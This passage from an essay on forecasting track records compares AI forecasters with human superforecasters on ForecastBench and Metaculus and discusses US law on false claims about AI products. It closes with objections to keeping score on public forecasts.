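Editors and committees have to choose whom to listen to, and without track records they will choose by fame, job title or confidence. Records predict accuracy within a subject. Good Authority reports that superforecasters from the second year of the intelligence tournament increased their lead in the third. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back toward the average. Records also show large differences between groups. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored at about the level of the bottom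 3% of participants.

A short track record should only partly change how much a listener trusts a forecaster. Suppose a witness gives an event a 90% chance, and 12 of the 20 events to which she previously gave 90% have happened. Her record alone would turn her 90% into 60%, but 20 events are few. A listener who initially trusts her could represent that trust as ten imaginary forecasts, nine of them correct. Adding the real ones gives 21 correct out of 30, or 70%. With 200 real forecasts and the same success rate, the answer would be about 61%, because the initial trust would have little effect.

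If nobody has a useful record, the median of several forecasts is a good substitute. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. A reporter with little time can therefore usefully print the median and the trend beside the boldest quotation.

### A second opinion for eight dollars

AI forecasters could supply another probability estimate for almost any claim. Most are general models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that guides their research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one made by FutureSearch how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. It cited 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. At that price, a newspaper could check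 240 claims a year for about $1,900.

People disagree about whether AI forecasts are as good as a top human's, and most people in the debate have something to sell or defend. In July 2026, ForecastBench's organizers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. That is consistent with parity, but also with a modest difference that the test was too weak to detect.

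Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the humans had forecast only once, in July 2024, and mostly alone. Normally they discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The company also objected that many questions could be settled from sports or climate databases, unlike the problems clients bring. Superforecasters raised similar doubts in a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). One pointed out that if enough AI systems took the test, one of them would eventually pass by chance.

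Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying crowd forecasts. On half of the questions, forecasters see a price from a prediction market or a similar crowd forecast. One older model's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were given, and that none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices.

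Dominus also compared how ForecastBench's own basic models performed with and without being shown the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 71. A columnist's claim about AI usually has no market price, so a basic chatbot's opinion of it may be worth very little. Specialized systems do much more research than these basic models, but an editor should ask for their results on questions without a market price.

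Metaculus provides a fairer contest, because its professionals and bots answer the same current questions. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Good Judgment cited Metaculus' professionals as leading "by a large margin", which the 2026 results don't support. But a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so an editor's choice of bots matters a great deal.

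On ordinary short-term questions, the best AI forecasters are probably close to the best humans. Both have done much worse at forecasting AI capabilities. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI produced the Navier–Stokes proof within months. The prize rules probably don't explain the low figure, since a question that required the institute's two-year wait would have deserved almost 0%.

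Events with a 5% chance do happen, but this error was in the same direction as many earlier ones. Suppose a reader had thought it equally likely that the 5% was right and that forecasters had underestimated AI progress so much that the true chance was 40%. After the proof, the reader should have been about 89% confident in the 40% figure. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that AI is a special case. Either way, agreement between human and AI forecasters only weakly confirms a claim about AI, because both groups made the same mistake.

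Even a forecast that is too low can show that a claim of "never" is unreasonable. If an AI forecaster gives an achievement a 5% chance each year, the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An editor can then ask a columnist who wrote "never" why the chance should be zero.

Agencies should be more careful about asking AI forecasters to compare policies. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate answer to such a question can mislead. If Congress is more likely to pass an AI safety law after a run of accidents, a correct forecast may show more accidents with the law than without it, even if the law prevents some. Researchers at the Institute are studying this with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can replay a saved game and change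 only one decision.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks AI's greatest use may be to explain what makes an outcome more or less likely, since decision makers find a lone probability hard to use. He is a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans and has since changed his mind. He also tells readers that he has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, which is the kind of disclosure that committees should expect from witnesses.

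People may still reject whichever forecasts they dislike. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, which his movement is spending heavily to bring about. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided the question was probably outside their competence, and admitted he had rejected them the first time they really challenged his worldview.

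### What the law covers

US regulators treat a false statement about what a product does now as deception. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The two firms paid a combined $400,000. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said tests had found 53% accuracy on general text.

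Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a lawsuit against a public company over a forward-looking statement, such as a forecast, if it came with meaningful warnings or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection doesn't apply to cases brought by the SEC, statements made in an initial public offering, or companies that don't file public reports.

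An executive who sincerely predicts superhuman AI by next year has usually broken no law, even if the forecast is poor. But "our model already does this, and next year it will do everything" combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and only the forecast has that protection. Reporters can make the same distinction and ask for evidence of the present claim now.

### Objections to keeping score

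Critics worry that scoring will discourage dissent. A scientist who warns of unlikely dangers will usually see nothing happen, and may stop speaking up if newspapers report each warning as a miss. Scoring the scientist's probabilities offers much more protection than judging each warning right or wrong. Suppose most experts give each of ten dangers a 2% chance and a dissenter gives each 10%. If one of the ten happens, the dissenter's average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.090 and the majority's is 0.096, so the dissenter does better despite nine false alarms. If none happens, the dissenter does worse by less than 0.01.

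This reply doesn't remove the problem, because colleagues and readers may mock the false alarms without looking at the score. Keeping records would also discourage some people from forecasting more than others. A famous executive can decline to give a number and still get quoted, while a junior researcher may fear losing a job over one bad forecast. Editors can reduce this disparity by reporting when powerful people decline to give a number, and by keeping records only for those who regularly make public forecasts.

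Scoring also favors short-term questions, since nobody can grade a forecast for 2050 now. In mid-2026, both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A committee that considered only claims it could soon score would have to ignore these forecasts.

The usual remedy is to ask people who disagree about 2050 how their predictions for 2028 differ. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will be some evidence about whose view of AI is more accurate, though two people can agree about every milestone before 2030 and still disagree about the danger. Legislators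 can prepare for the most serious AI risks without first agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners do this for plausible attacks.

A third worry is that people will use track records selectively to attack their opponents. A company fighting a safety bill could circulate its critics' failed forecasts and leave out its own, and a skeptic could do the same to the company. Rules chosen in advance, staff from both parties and a right of reply all help, but nobody can stop a lobbyist from quoting only part of a record. Publishing the whole record at least lets the target cite what the lobbyist left out.

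Even a complete and accurate record can mislead people if they use it to dismiss an argument that doesn't depend on a forecast. Marcus was badly wrong about AI and mathematics, but OpenAI still owes him an answer when he asks how often its model failed before producing its published proofs.
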